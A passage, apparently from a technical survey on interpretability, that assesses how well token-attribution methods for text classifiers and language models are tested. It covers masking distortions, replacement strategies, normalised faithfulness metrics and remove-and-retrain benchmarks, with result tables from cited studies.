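To test a remedy, they trained the models further, rewarding correct answers on normal examples and uncertainty on the shortened ones. Accuracy barely changed, going from 77.4% to 78.0% on SQuAD and from 61.6% to 61.5% on VQA, and staying at 85.7% on SNLI. The average remainder grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. So models with nearly the same accuracy on whole texts can have remainders of quite different lengths, which is hard to explain if the remainder simply shows what the model uses. Still,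 an average of two to three words was enough to keep the decision on SNLI and VQA even after the extra training.

Both readings seem partly right, at different points in the search. Removing "Broncos" left the question almost intact, so we can learn something from it about how the model reads questions. We can learn much less from the fact that "did" remained. That word may not even have contributed to the answer, since the model still had the whole paragraph and might have picked the same passage with no question at all. Carter and colleagues' search guards against this by returning no sufficient subset if the fully masked input already reaches the threshold. Running the classifier on an empty question would be an equally easy check for input reduction.

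Fragments that look meaningless can still carry real information about the class. In the 2020 image study, the selected 5% of pixels looked like noise to people, but new networks trained only on such pixels lost little accuracy on test images. The study concludes that the pixels hold real statistical patterns in the dataset that are unrelated to what the pictures show. However, the original network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, so the choice itself may have leaked some information about the class. For text, when a sufficient subset of tokens looks nonsensical, it is worth checking the training data before dismissing the subset as an artifact.

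### Sets whose removal flips the decision

A flipping set is a set of tokens whose removal changes the decision. Sufficient subsets limit how small it can be. If adding tokens never lowers the classifier's output, every flipping set must contain at least one token from each sufficient subset, because any sufficient subset left intact would preserve the decision. In the film review, both "loved" and "superb" have to be removed, and a text with three disjoint sufficient subsets needs at least three tokens removed. For real classifiers this is only a rule of thumb, because they also respond to evidence against a class.

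Carter and colleagues' search also produces a flipping set, because masking all the sufficient subsets together takes the output below the threshold. That set is often larger than necessary, since masking one token from each subset might have been enough. Carter and colleagues chose not to search for flipping sets directly because they think the results can be adversarial artifacts that are hard to interpret. A short list of words may flip a decision because removing them leaves a text that the classifier handles erratically.

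Another way to look for flips is to set an attention weight to zero, which leaves the words unchanged. Serrano and Smith did this with the largest attention weight, and separately with another weight chosen at random. If attention reflects importance, almost all flips should come from removing the largest weight. The results broadly fit this pattern, although on some datasets the random weight alone caused a fair number of flips. In many cases neither removal changed the decision, even in networks that typically spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences. In those cases the top sentence was not a flipping set by itself, so calling it the reason for the decision would be an overstatement.

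Serrano and Smith also found that ranking attention weights using gradients often predicted the effect of removing them better than ranking them by size did. Removing the largest weights first will therefore often remove more than necessary to flip the decision, so a large set found this way doesn't prove that the decision depended on many parts of the text.

A single token can nevertheless have far too much influence. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) explains how training can cause this. Attention weights come from a softmax, so they sum to 1, and a token can only gain weight if others lose it. A token that starts with a slight advantage gets a little more weight, so training changes its vector more than the others, and the stronger vector then gets still more weight. For a simplified model with a standard classification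 loss, the paper proves that one token ends up with all the weight, even though many other weightings would fit the data equally well.

Varre and colleagues then trained small transformers on an artificial task with four labels. Each label had its own group of tokens, and each text contained tokens from only one group, so any token was enough to identify the label. They took pairs of texts with different labels and swapped their most-attended tokens. With one layer and one attention head, the swap easily flipped the decision, although every other token still belonged to the original label's group. The effect weakened as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

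The experiment replaces a token with one that carries contrary evidence, which is a stronger intervention than deleting it. Deleting the favoured token would probably have changed nothing, since the network could have attended to another token from the same group. The token could therefore have a leave-one-out score near zero even though its position is the only one where a substitution reverses the decision. One-token flips should be harder to produce in full-sized language models, at least by this method, because those models have many heads and layers.

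### How much text language models need

More recent work studies large language models instead of small purpose-built classifiers. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) compared ten attribution methods on six such models. Their own method, also called Noiser, adds a little noise to each token's embedding and measures how much the output's probability falls. The task was to predict a missing word, as in "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of". To find the smallest share of tokens each method needed, they removed the lowest-ranked tokens one by one until a second, larger model could no longer supply the right word. Occlusion, which hides parts of the input and is closely related to leave-one-out, needed the fewest tokens. LIME and Noiser came next, nearly tied.

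These minimum shares are not sufficient subsets in the earlier sense, because the test uses a second, capable model to check whether the remaining words are informative. Those words might be enough for the second model but not for the model being explained, or the other way round. The removal also stops at the second model's first wrong prediction, and as the handwritten 9 showed, a smaller set can lie beyond that point.

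Another result from the same experiments is less encouraging for short explanations. When the judge saw the top-ranked half of the words, it recovered the right answer for 51% of the prompts with occlusion, 45% with Noiser, 39% with LIME and 20% with integrated gradients. These prompts are short, and a fact about a person usually depends on both the name and the relation, so the judge is unlikely to recover the answer if either is missing.

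Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) tested language models directly as classifiers in *FRUGALPROMPT*, which aimed to make prompts cheaper by dropping unimportant tokens. They scored every token with one of two methods. GlobEnc combines attention weights with the size of the vectors they apply to, while DecompX traces each token's contribution through all parts of the network. They then kept the top 80%, 60% or 50% of tokens in their original order and gave the shortened text to five models. Newer models have since overtaken all five.

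With GlobEnc, sentiment classification of film reviews held up well. At half the tokens, accuracy was between 0.918 and 0.938 across the five models, compared with 0.949 to 0.957 for full reviews. Multiple-choice questions that need common sense lost 5 to 10 percentage points. School mathematics problems collapsed. For one of the models, OpenAI's o3-mini, Raiyan and colleagues also kept random tokens and the lowest-ranked ones:

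| Tokens given to o3-mini | Film reviews, accuracy | Mathematics, share solved |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.957 | 0.961 |
| Top 80%, GlobEnc | 0.956 | 0.724 |
| Top 50%, GlobEnc | 0.932 | 0.332 |
| Top 50%, DecompX | 0.641 | 0.533 |
| Random 50% (two runs) | 0.886 and 0.893 | 0.058 and 0.011 |
| Bottom 50%, GlobEnc | 0.626 | 0.014 |
| Bottom 50%, DecompX | 0.696 | 0.014 |

Removing half the tokens at random from the film reviews lowers accuracy by only about seven points, so most of GlobEnc's 0.932 reflects how redundant the reviews are, and its ranking adds about four points. Keeping the half that DecompX ranked highest gave lower accuracy than keeping a random half, and even lower than keeping the half it ranked lowest. On mathematics, however, DecompX did better than GlobEnc.

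Raiyan and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the test reviews and their labels during training, which would explain why random tokens work so well. Redundancy seems the simpler explanation. One might expect a model that had memorised the labels to score above 0.626 on the bottom half of a review, where guessing would give 0.5.

Another reason for caution is that the scores came from a separate, much smaller encoder. The beer review and image experiments showed that a selection made for one network can work poorly for another, which may partly explain DecompX's strange result. The study also measured accuracy against the true labels, and accuracy can stay the same while some decisions change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Half of a review is also far more than the 3.9% that was enough for the LSTM, so these figures cannot show that a handful of tokens would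 be enough for a language model.

### Decisions that a few tokens cannot carry

Mathematics is the clearest case. Every number in a word problem matters, as do small words such as "each" and "fewer", so even the best ranking at 80% of the tokens cost o3-mini eleven points. Raiyan and colleagues derive a bound that helps to explain how tokens with low scores can matter together. If *D* is the set of *q* deleted tokens and $s_i$ is the score of token *i*, then

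$$\text{increase in loss} \;\le\; C \sum_{i \in D} s_i + \frac{\gamma}{2}\, q(q-1).$$

Here *C* limits the harm that deleting one token can do relative to its score, and $\gamma$ limits the extra harm when two deletions combine. The sum stays small if all the deleted tokens have low scores. The last term counts pairs of deleted tokens, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of deletions. For example, 100 deleted tokens form 4,950 pairs. Where tokens depend on each other, as the quantities in a calculation do, $\gamma$ is large, and deletions can do a lot of harm even if their total score is low. The bound assumes that *C* and $\gamma$ exist for the task, and it provides no way to know in advance whether they are small.

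Carter and colleagues' search for a sufficient subset returns no tokens when the fully masked text already gets the same decision. For example, a filter for abusive comments typically labels a text harmless unless something in it suggests abuse, so it would give an empty text the same label. An attribution method will still rank the words of a harmless comment and highlight the top five, but those words can't show that the whole text is free of abuse, which is what the label depends on.

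## Removing tokens without distorting the test

Every test so far compares the classifier's output for a full text with its output for a copy with some tokens removed. This comparison isolates the effect of the missing evidence only if the copy differs from the original in no other way. But a review with nine words left among 170 mask symbols is also unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

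### Why masking can mislead

An input is out-of-distribution if it doesn't resemble the model's training data. Many text classifiers start from BERT or RoBERTa, language models trained to fill in masked words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) points out that this training usually masks only 12% or 15% of a text. Sufficiency tests often mask 50% to 95%. Later training on a classification task normally includes no masks, so the model may also lose the ability to handle them.

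The damage grows with the number of missing tokens. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted tokens from the inputs of three BERT classifiers. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points, while deleting about half lowered it by 16.4 to 25.7. Some of this drop comes from lost information rather than distorted input, and accuracy alone can't separate the two. Still, distortion probably affects leave-one-out scores less than tests that remove most of a text.

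Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain the problem more precisely. They accept that replacing tokens causes the change in a trained classifier's output, but object that the new output can depend largely on the random starting weights and the training settings if training never included inputs like the altered one. For example, suppose BERT learns to classify the sentiment of single words. Leave-one-out scores each word by replacing it with a mask symbol, so it always compares the word with a lone mask, which was never an input during training.

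Suppose one training run gives the lone mask a 0.9 probability of being positive and another gives it 0.2. A word that both runs give a probability of 0.95 then scores 0.05 in the first and 0.75 in the second, even though both classifiers learned the same thing about it. People expect an attribution to show what the classifier learned from its data, but most of this difference comes from chance.

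### What to put in a token's place

Hase and colleagues compared five ways to replace removed tokens. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, SNLI and SST-2 (sentences from film reviews). They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They removed the same tokens for each replacement, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the replacement.

| Replacement | What the classifier receives | Result |
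|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The full text, with attention to the removed tokens blocked | One of the two best |
| Mask symbol | A mask symbol for each removed token | One of the two best |
| Deletion | A shorter text | Up to 4.72 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero embedding | A vector of zeros for each removed token | Up to 10.45 points below the mask symbol (BERT, SST-2) |
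| Language model's guesses | Plausible words, with the predictions averaged over many guesses | Often more than 10 points below the best |

For classifiers trained in the ordinary way, Hase and colleagues recommend removing tokens with the attention mask or the mask symbol. They did not test replacing tokens with an average embedding, another common choice. In principle, an average embedding has the same weakness as a zero embedding, because no real token has that vector.

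The poor result for replacements guessed by a language model is surprising, since they produce the most natural text. One likely reason is that the guessed words add new evidence. If 80% of a review is missing, a fluent completion may easily express the opposite opinion. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure here, because a replacement can shift the classifier's probabilities while accuracy stays high.

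Guessing has another problem when only one word is missing, because the language model often guesses the original word. Pham and colleagues compared deletion with input marginalization, which replaces a word with BERT's guesses and weights each result by how likely BERT considers the guess. On MultiRC, a dataset of questions about paragraphs, the average absolute score per token was 0.09 with deletion and 0.02 with BERT's guesses. The classifier and texts were the same, so the difference came from the replacement method. The gap was smaller on film reviews (0.22 with deletion and 0.17 with BERT's guesses), and on e-SNLI both averages were 0.15.

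The arithmetic explains the shrinkage. BERT's first guess was the original word 49% of the time on the film reviews, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC. In those cases it gave the word an average probability of at least 0.81. Let $f$ be the classifier's output for the original text and $g$ its average output for the other guesses. The word's score on the probability scale is then

$$f - (0.81f + 0.19g) = 0.19\,(f-g),$$

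which cannot exceed 0.19, however much the classifier relies on the word. In the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT was almost certain of "hot", so the word scored close to zero. It stayed there even when Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final layer with random weights. The score reflected how predictable the word was, and hardly depended on the classifier at all.

The choice of replacement can also affect which attribution method scores best in a removal test. Pham and colleagues removed up to 20% of the tokens in SST-2 sentences, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the area under the curve of the remaining probability, where lower values are better.

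| How the test removes tokens | Scores computed by deletion | Scores computed from BERT's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| BERT's top guess | 0.507 | 0.492 |

Each attribution method did better when the test replaced tokens the same way the method did. The earlier claim that replacing tokens with BERT's guesses gives better attributions relied on a test that also used BERT's guesses. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can have the same bias, so a test should use at least one kind of replacement that the attribution method did not.

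Natural replacements may be more useful when many words are missing. LIME removes about half the words at a time, and filling the gaps with BERT's guesses improved its results in tests that retrained the classifier. The change did not bring LIME's top words closer to the ones people had marked.

### Training the classifier on masked texts

A more thorough remedy is to train the classifier on texts with missing tokens. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the original label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 points but raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. The differences between replacements almost disappeared; the largest was 2.23 points, between the attention mask and the zero embedding with 80% of tokens removed.

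When every token is masked, a classifier trained this way should also assign each class a probability close to its frequency in the training data, because the input gives it no other information. This gives removal scores a meaningful zero point.

Removal scores often looked worse after this training. Hase and colleagues tried a random search that drew many sets of tokens for each text, usually limited to 1,000 runs, and kept the best set. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, its best comprehensiveness was 0.558 for ordinary classifiers and 0.316 for those trained on masked texts. On SNLI, its sufficiency worsened from −0.015 to 0.154. Hase and colleagues think an ordinary classifier reacts so erratically to strange inputs that a search can easily find tokens whose removal sends the probability towards 0 or 1. A good score may therefore come partly from exploiting that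 behaviour.

The same search, though it uses only random trial and error, beat the attribution method LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, so LIME's top tokens were often not the best set to keep.

Madsen and colleagues use a similar training method but vary the masking rate from 0% to 100%. Half of each batch stays unmasked to protect accuracy on normal texts. They call the result a faithfulness measurable model, because it allows removal tests on the very classifier that will be used. The test then has three steps:

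1. Mask the top 10% of tokens, compute the attributions again on the masked text, mask another 10%, and continue until nothing is left.
2. At each stage, check whether the network's internal vectors look like those it produces for randomly masked validation texts.
3. Compare the classifier's performance with its performance when the same number of random tokens is masked. The attributions count as faithful only if masking the top tokens does more damage.

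The check in the second step is needed because the tokens removed depend on the explanation and so aren't random. A review with all its adjectives removed may still differ from what the classifier saw in training, even if it was trained on text with tokens removed at random. The check gives a p-value, so it can detect a mismatch but can't prove that there is none.

Madsen and colleagues applied this approach to RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets. Attribution methods that hide tokens were generally more faithful than gradient methods, which makes sense because the model had already been trained on inputs with hidden tokens.

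Both versions require control over training. An auditor who receives a finished classifier can't use them without changing the model under investigation.

### Correcting the output of a finished classifier

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* offers a cheaper option for that situation. It defines missingness bias by comparing how often the classifier chooses each class before and after random masking. If $p_c$ is the share of full texts assigned to class *c* and $q_c$ is the share of masked texts, the bias is

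$$\sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

For example, suppose a classifier labels 50% of full reviews positive, but 80% of the same reviews positive once half the words are masked. The bias is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. It would be zero if masking left the share of positive labels unchanged.

The remedy adjusts the network's logits, the class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities, without changing the network itself. It replaces the vector of logits $z$ with $Wz+b$, choosing $W$ and $b$ so that predictions for masked texts match the classifier's predictions for the full texts as closely as possible. With two classes, this requires fitting only six numbers. The bias from masking depends on how much of the text is missing, so the paper recommends a separate correction for each masking rate.

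The experiments covered medical images, patient records and exam questions, with Llama-3.1-8B answering the questions. The correction often reduced the bias more than retraining did, and it did not lower accuracy. The paper concludes that the bias is often a superficial feature of the output rather than a deep flaw in the network.

The definition wrongly treats every shift in class shares as a distortion. A filter for abusive comments should label more comments harmless when half the words are missing, since the abuse may be among the missing words. Correcting that shift would hide a real loss of evidence. The measure can also be zero when many individual predictions have changed, if the changes cancel out, so it works best as a warning sign. The method also needs logits, which commercial language models may not provide.

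### Masking in proportion to the scores

Ordinary removal tests treat the top-k tokens alike, even if the first scores 0.9 and the fifth 0.1. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Soft sufficiency randomly blanks parts of each token's embedding, keeping more of the embedding if the token has a high score. Soft comprehensiveness keeps less of it if the score is high. Neither needs a value for k, so both test the whole list of scores. Both are also normalised so that higher values are better, unlike ordinary sufficiency.

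*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found a serious flaw in a later version of these measures, in which a token's score is the probability of keeping its whole embedding. The expected number of words kept is then the sum of the scores, so a method with higher scores preserves more of the text. On film reviews given to Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients kept an average of 18 words and random scores kept 80. The random scores achieved a better soft sufficiency, 0.132 compared with 0.089, because they were larger, so the measure does not capture faithfulness.

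Ghasemi Madani and colleagues evaluated attribution methods by adding the two soft scores. Their comparison may therefore have the same problem, unless they equalised the average scores first.

The 2026 revision raises every score to the same power, chosen so that each method keeps an equal share of the text. For example, a test with scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 would keep 1.11 tokens on average. Their square roots, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, would keep 1.7 tokens on average without changing the order. The revised test repeats this for shares from 5% to 95%.

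Random scores then had the lowest average soft sufficiency of the nine methods on both Llama and Mistral, but on comprehensiveness they still beat at least two real attribution methods on each model. The real methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the text, which is a problem for anyone who reads only the top few tokens. The revision doesn't establish whether the models need more context than a few words provide or whether the methods rank the wrong tokens at the top.

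Soft masking doesn't make the inputs natural either. It still replaces embeddings with zeros, a method that did badly in Hase and colleagues' comparison, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that the altered inputs may differ from real text.

### Why equal scores can mean different things

Even a perfectly neutral replacement would leave a problem of scale. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with two linear models, each with four inputs equal to 1. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1.0. Because the models are linear, the weights are the correct attributions.

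Removing the inputs from most to least important lowers the output as follows:

| Model | After 1 removal | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Average (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Removing the inputs in the opposite order gives sufficiency scores of 0.50 and 0.35. Both explanations are perfect, but the second model scores better on both measures because it concentrates its weight on fewer inputs.

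Normalised AOPC corrects for this by finding the highest and lowest scores that any removal order could achieve for the same model and text:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}} .$$

This follows the algorithm in Edin and colleagues' paper. The paper's printed equation instead subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would make every score zero or negative. With the correct formula, both perfect explanations score 1 on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency. The lower and upper limits are 0.50 and 0.75 for the first model, and 0.35 and 0.90 for the second. An imperfect ranking with an AOPC of 0.675 would therefore score 0.70 on the first model and 0.59 on the second.

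Real classifiers differ even more. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for a BERT classifier. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT classifier.

Edin and colleagues then checked how much normalising changed the rankings in longer texts. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings before and after, where 1 means the order stayed the same.

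| Dataset | Ranking of classifiers, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of classifiers, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalising mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within one classifier, but it often changed the ranking of classifiers. Sufficiency on SNLI was the exception. Edin and colleagues therefore recommend normalising whenever a study compares classifiers or interprets a single score. They found eleven studies that had compared raw scores across models, including one by Hase and colleagues. The objection to raw scores is less serious for that study than it sounds, because a search for the best set of tokens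 roughly estimates the upper limit, and the comparison was meant to show that training had changed what such a search could find.

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) still compared raw scores in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, where they tested five language models before and after removing attention layers. When Llama-2 lost eight layers, its accuracy on BoolQ fell only from 0.777 to 0.765, but LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.282 to 0.112. LIME might explain the smaller model less faithfully. But Tropeano and colleagues note that a general drop in confidence would lower both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and sufficiency also fell, from 0.092 to 0.072. Raw scores can't show which of these caused the drop in comprehensiveness.

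Finding the exact limits requires trying every removal order, which is feasible only for very short texts. Edin and colleagues approximate them with a beam search, which extends only the most promising orders at each step. Keeping five orders was enough on most datasets, and a 100-token text took about a minute on a fast graphics processor. On AG-News, 1,000 orders were necessary, possibly because the classifiers' output changes only when several words are removed together.

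*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) uses a correction that needs much less computation, with only one extra run. It divides comprehensiveness by the fall in probability when every token is removed. For "loved" and "superb" in the film review, that gives 0.711 / 0.823, or 86% of the possible fall. This adjusts for differences in confidence, but it would not help with the two linear models. Both lose their entire output of 1.0 when every token is removed, so their scores would stay at 0.75 and 0.90.

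### What sufficiency fails to predict

A good sufficiency score may not mean that the chosen tokens are informative. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested this in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, using four models, six datasets and words that people had marked as evidence. If sufficiency measured how informative the words were, training a classifier to pay attention to them should help most where sufficiency was best, and a second model should identify words with good sufficiency more easily. The experiments supported neither prediction.

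Better sufficiency didn't go with more accurate predictions either, and some models were more accurate on texts with worse sufficiency. Kamp and colleagues compared the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency scores, where higher is worse, with the tenth with the lowest. On the tasks where attention training had helped most, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the texts with the worst scores. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

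When the classifier is wrong, the sufficiency score probably looks good partly because Kamp and colleagues measured the probability of the correct class. That probability is already low for the full text, so it can't fall much.

Kamp and colleagues suggest the useful name "contextual impact" for the measure, because it shows how much the rest of the text changes the prediction. A score near zero means that the discarded words made little overall difference, possibly because some supported the decision and others opposed it. It doesn't show that the remaining words are good evidence for the right answer. The study found similar scores whether the other words were deleted or masked, so the choice between the two methods may matter little, although both could distort the scores in the same way.

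### A procedure with a random comparison

Someone who wants to test a list of top tokens can put these precautions together as follows:

1. Choose two replacements before looking at the results, such as the mask symbol and deletion. At least one should differ from the replacement behind the attributions. GPT-style models often have no mask symbol, so Edin and colleagues used the end-of-sequence token for GPT-2.
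2. Mask random tokens in a few hundred ordinary texts, at the same rates as in the planned test, and see whether the class shares shift. If they shift for no good reason, train the classifier on masked texts or correct its output before going on.
3. Measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the top-k tokens. Then do the same for at least 100 random sets of k tokens from the same text.
4. Report how many of the random sets did as well as the top-k tokens, for each measure and each replacement.
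5. Normalise the scores before comparing different classifiers, or before calling a single score high or low.

Masking random sets of the same number of tokens helps show how much of the effect comes from masking alone. If masking 20 tokens pushes every text towards "negative", masking 20 random tokens will produce the same push. This comparison can't remove all of the distortion, since top-ranked tokens tend to be content words, and masking them may leave a stranger text than masking a random mixture.

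The film review is short enough to check all 45 pairs of words. Removing "loved" and "superb" lowers the probability by 0.711. The average drop is 0.027 and no other pair lowers it by more than 0.062, so this pair's comprehensiveness is exceptional. Its sufficiency of 0.062 is good but not unusual, since 17 of the 45 pairs do at least as well. Any pair with one of the two strong words keeps the review classified as positive.

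## How far down a ranking stays informative

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores for the top five tokens give no information about the twentieth. To find where a ranking stops being useful, researchers remove more and more of the text in ranked order and compare the damage with that from random removal. They can train a new classifier on the altered text at every stage to keep the heavy alterations from distorting the result.

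### Retraining after each removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this test for images and called it ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Train a network and score every pixel of every image, in both the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with an average colour. Make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
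3. Train new networks from scratch on each version and measure their accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels. A good ranking should lower accuracy more than random removal does.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original network was 76.68% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information. Plain gradients and integrated gradients looked useful without retraining, but did worse than a random ranking with it.

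ROAR can underrate a correct ranking when the text is redundant. Suppose a classifier labels "The movie is great. I really liked it." as positive because of "great", and an attribution method correctly ranks that word first. ROAR masks "great" and trains a new classifier, which learns to use "liked" instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct ranking looks no better than a random one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A fall in accuracy is therefore evidence for the ranking, but steady accuracy is as ambiguous as a low comprehensiveness score.

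### Recomputing the scores

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapts the test to text and changes it to handle redundancy. This version, Recursive ROAR, masks the top 10% of tokens, trains a new classifier, and uses that classifier to rescore the remaining tokens. It repeats this, masking another 10% each round, until no tokens are left. If the new classifier has switched to relying on "liked", a faithful method will rank that word highly, and the next round will mask it.

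One test of recursive ROAR used an artificial task from Hooker and colleagues, in which four of 16 input numbers carry the same information about the label and the other 12 carry none. The importance scores were the weights of a linear model. Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing the four informative numbers first, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

The main experiment used eight datasets:

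- film reviews (IMDB) and single sentences from film reviews (SST)
- hospital records, with one task about diabetes and another about anaemia
- SNLI, with its pairs of premise and hypothesis
- three sets of artificial questions (bAbI), which need one, two or three sentences of a passage to answer

The models were RoBERTa and an LSTM with attention. The four kinds of score were attention (for the LSTM only), gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. Each result is an average over five training runs.

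To summarise each curve, Madsen and colleagues measure the area between it and the curve for random masking. Let $p(r)$ be the performance after masking a fraction $r$ of the tokens in ranked order, and $b(r)$ the performance after masking the same fraction at random. The relative area between the curves, or RACU, is

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 [\,b(r)-p(r)\,]\,dr}{\int_0^1 [\,b(r)-b(1)\,]\,dr} .$$

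In practice, the areas are calculated from straight lines drawn between the 10% steps. The denominator is the area for an ideal ranking, which would bring performance down to the fully masked level at once. Suppose accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 50% under random masking, but masking by a ranking brings it to 50% once 20% of the tokens are masked. The RACU is then 80%. A ranking that is only as good as random gets zero, and a worse one gets a negative score.

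### Where the curves fall

Performance tended to drop most when about 10% or 20% of the tokens were masked. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the scores are best at ranking the most important tokens and become noisy for less important ones. The pattern was clearest for the bAbI questions with both models and for the diabetes records with the LSTM.

This describes the curves and is not a statistical test for a cut-off at 20%. It needs care for two reasons. Even a perfect ranking would produce its largest drop at the start, because performance cannot fall further once the useful evidence is gone. A flat curve therefore suggests noisy ranks only if performance is still well above the fully masked level. The recursive test also makes a new ranking in every round, so the tokens it masks between 40% and 50% are the top tokens of the fifth ranking and may have been anywhere in the first. Someone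 with only the original ranking has even less reason to trust its lower ranks, because redundant tokens may be scattered through them.

In a smaller experiment, Madsen and colleagues also masked exactly one token per round for up to ten rounds, retraining the model and recomputing the scores each time. The table compares the RoBERTa results with those from masking 10% of the text in a single round.

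| Dataset and score | Full text | One round of 10% | Ten rounds of one token | Fully masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, integrated gradients | 76% | 65% (about 51 tokens) | 55% | 45% |
| bAbI-3, gradients | 81% | 65% (about 30 tokens) | 30% | 18% |

On the diabetes records, masking ten tokens one at a time did almost twice as much damage as masking 51 from a single list. Masking many of the 51 must have had little further effect once the first few were gone, while tokens that could still support the decision were further down the list. So even within the top 10%, a single ranking can be a poor guide to which tokens matter together.

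The same percentage also covers very different numbers of tokens in different texts. The top 20% is four tokens in an average SST sentence, 36 in an average IMDB review, and about 100 in a long hospital record, of which RoBERTa reads only the first 512 tokens. A display of the five highest scores covers far less than 20% of anything longer than a sentence or two. Since the main curves have no points between 0% and 10%, they can't show where within the first 51 tokens of a record the ranking begins to fail.

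### The spread across tasks and models

No score was reliably best. The table gives the RACU in percent. It omits gradients multiplied by the input, which came first only once, on bAbI-1 with the LSTM.

| Dataset | Attention, LSTM | Gradients, LSTM | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Gradients, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
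| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| Anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients were the best of the three scores for RoBERTa on SNLI and the worst on all three bAbI tasks. On SNLI, they fell from 56.7 with RoBERTa to −13.9 with the LSTM. For the LSTM on the anaemia records, the gradient ranking was indistinguishable from random, so it was not known to be informative at any depth. A rule such as "trust the top 20%" therefore can't replace a test on the model and task in question.

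The −27.9 is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −77 to −10 and RoBERTa's accuracy on bAbI-3 varied a lot between training runs, even with the full text. Later results suggest that much of the problem lay in the test. The faithfulness measurable models that Madsen and colleagues proposed in 2023 allow the same recursive masking without retraining. The comparison below is for RoBERTa and integrated gradients. The first two columns of scores use rankings by absolute value, and the last uses signed values, so that tokens supporting the decision come first.

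| Dataset | With retraining | Without retraining | Without retraining, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI-3 | −27.9 | 100.9 | 152.5 |
| Diabetes | 26.1 | 90.5 | 115.8 |
| SNLI | 56.7 | 62.3 | 113.5 |
| IMDB | 35.1 | 35.4 | 77.3 |

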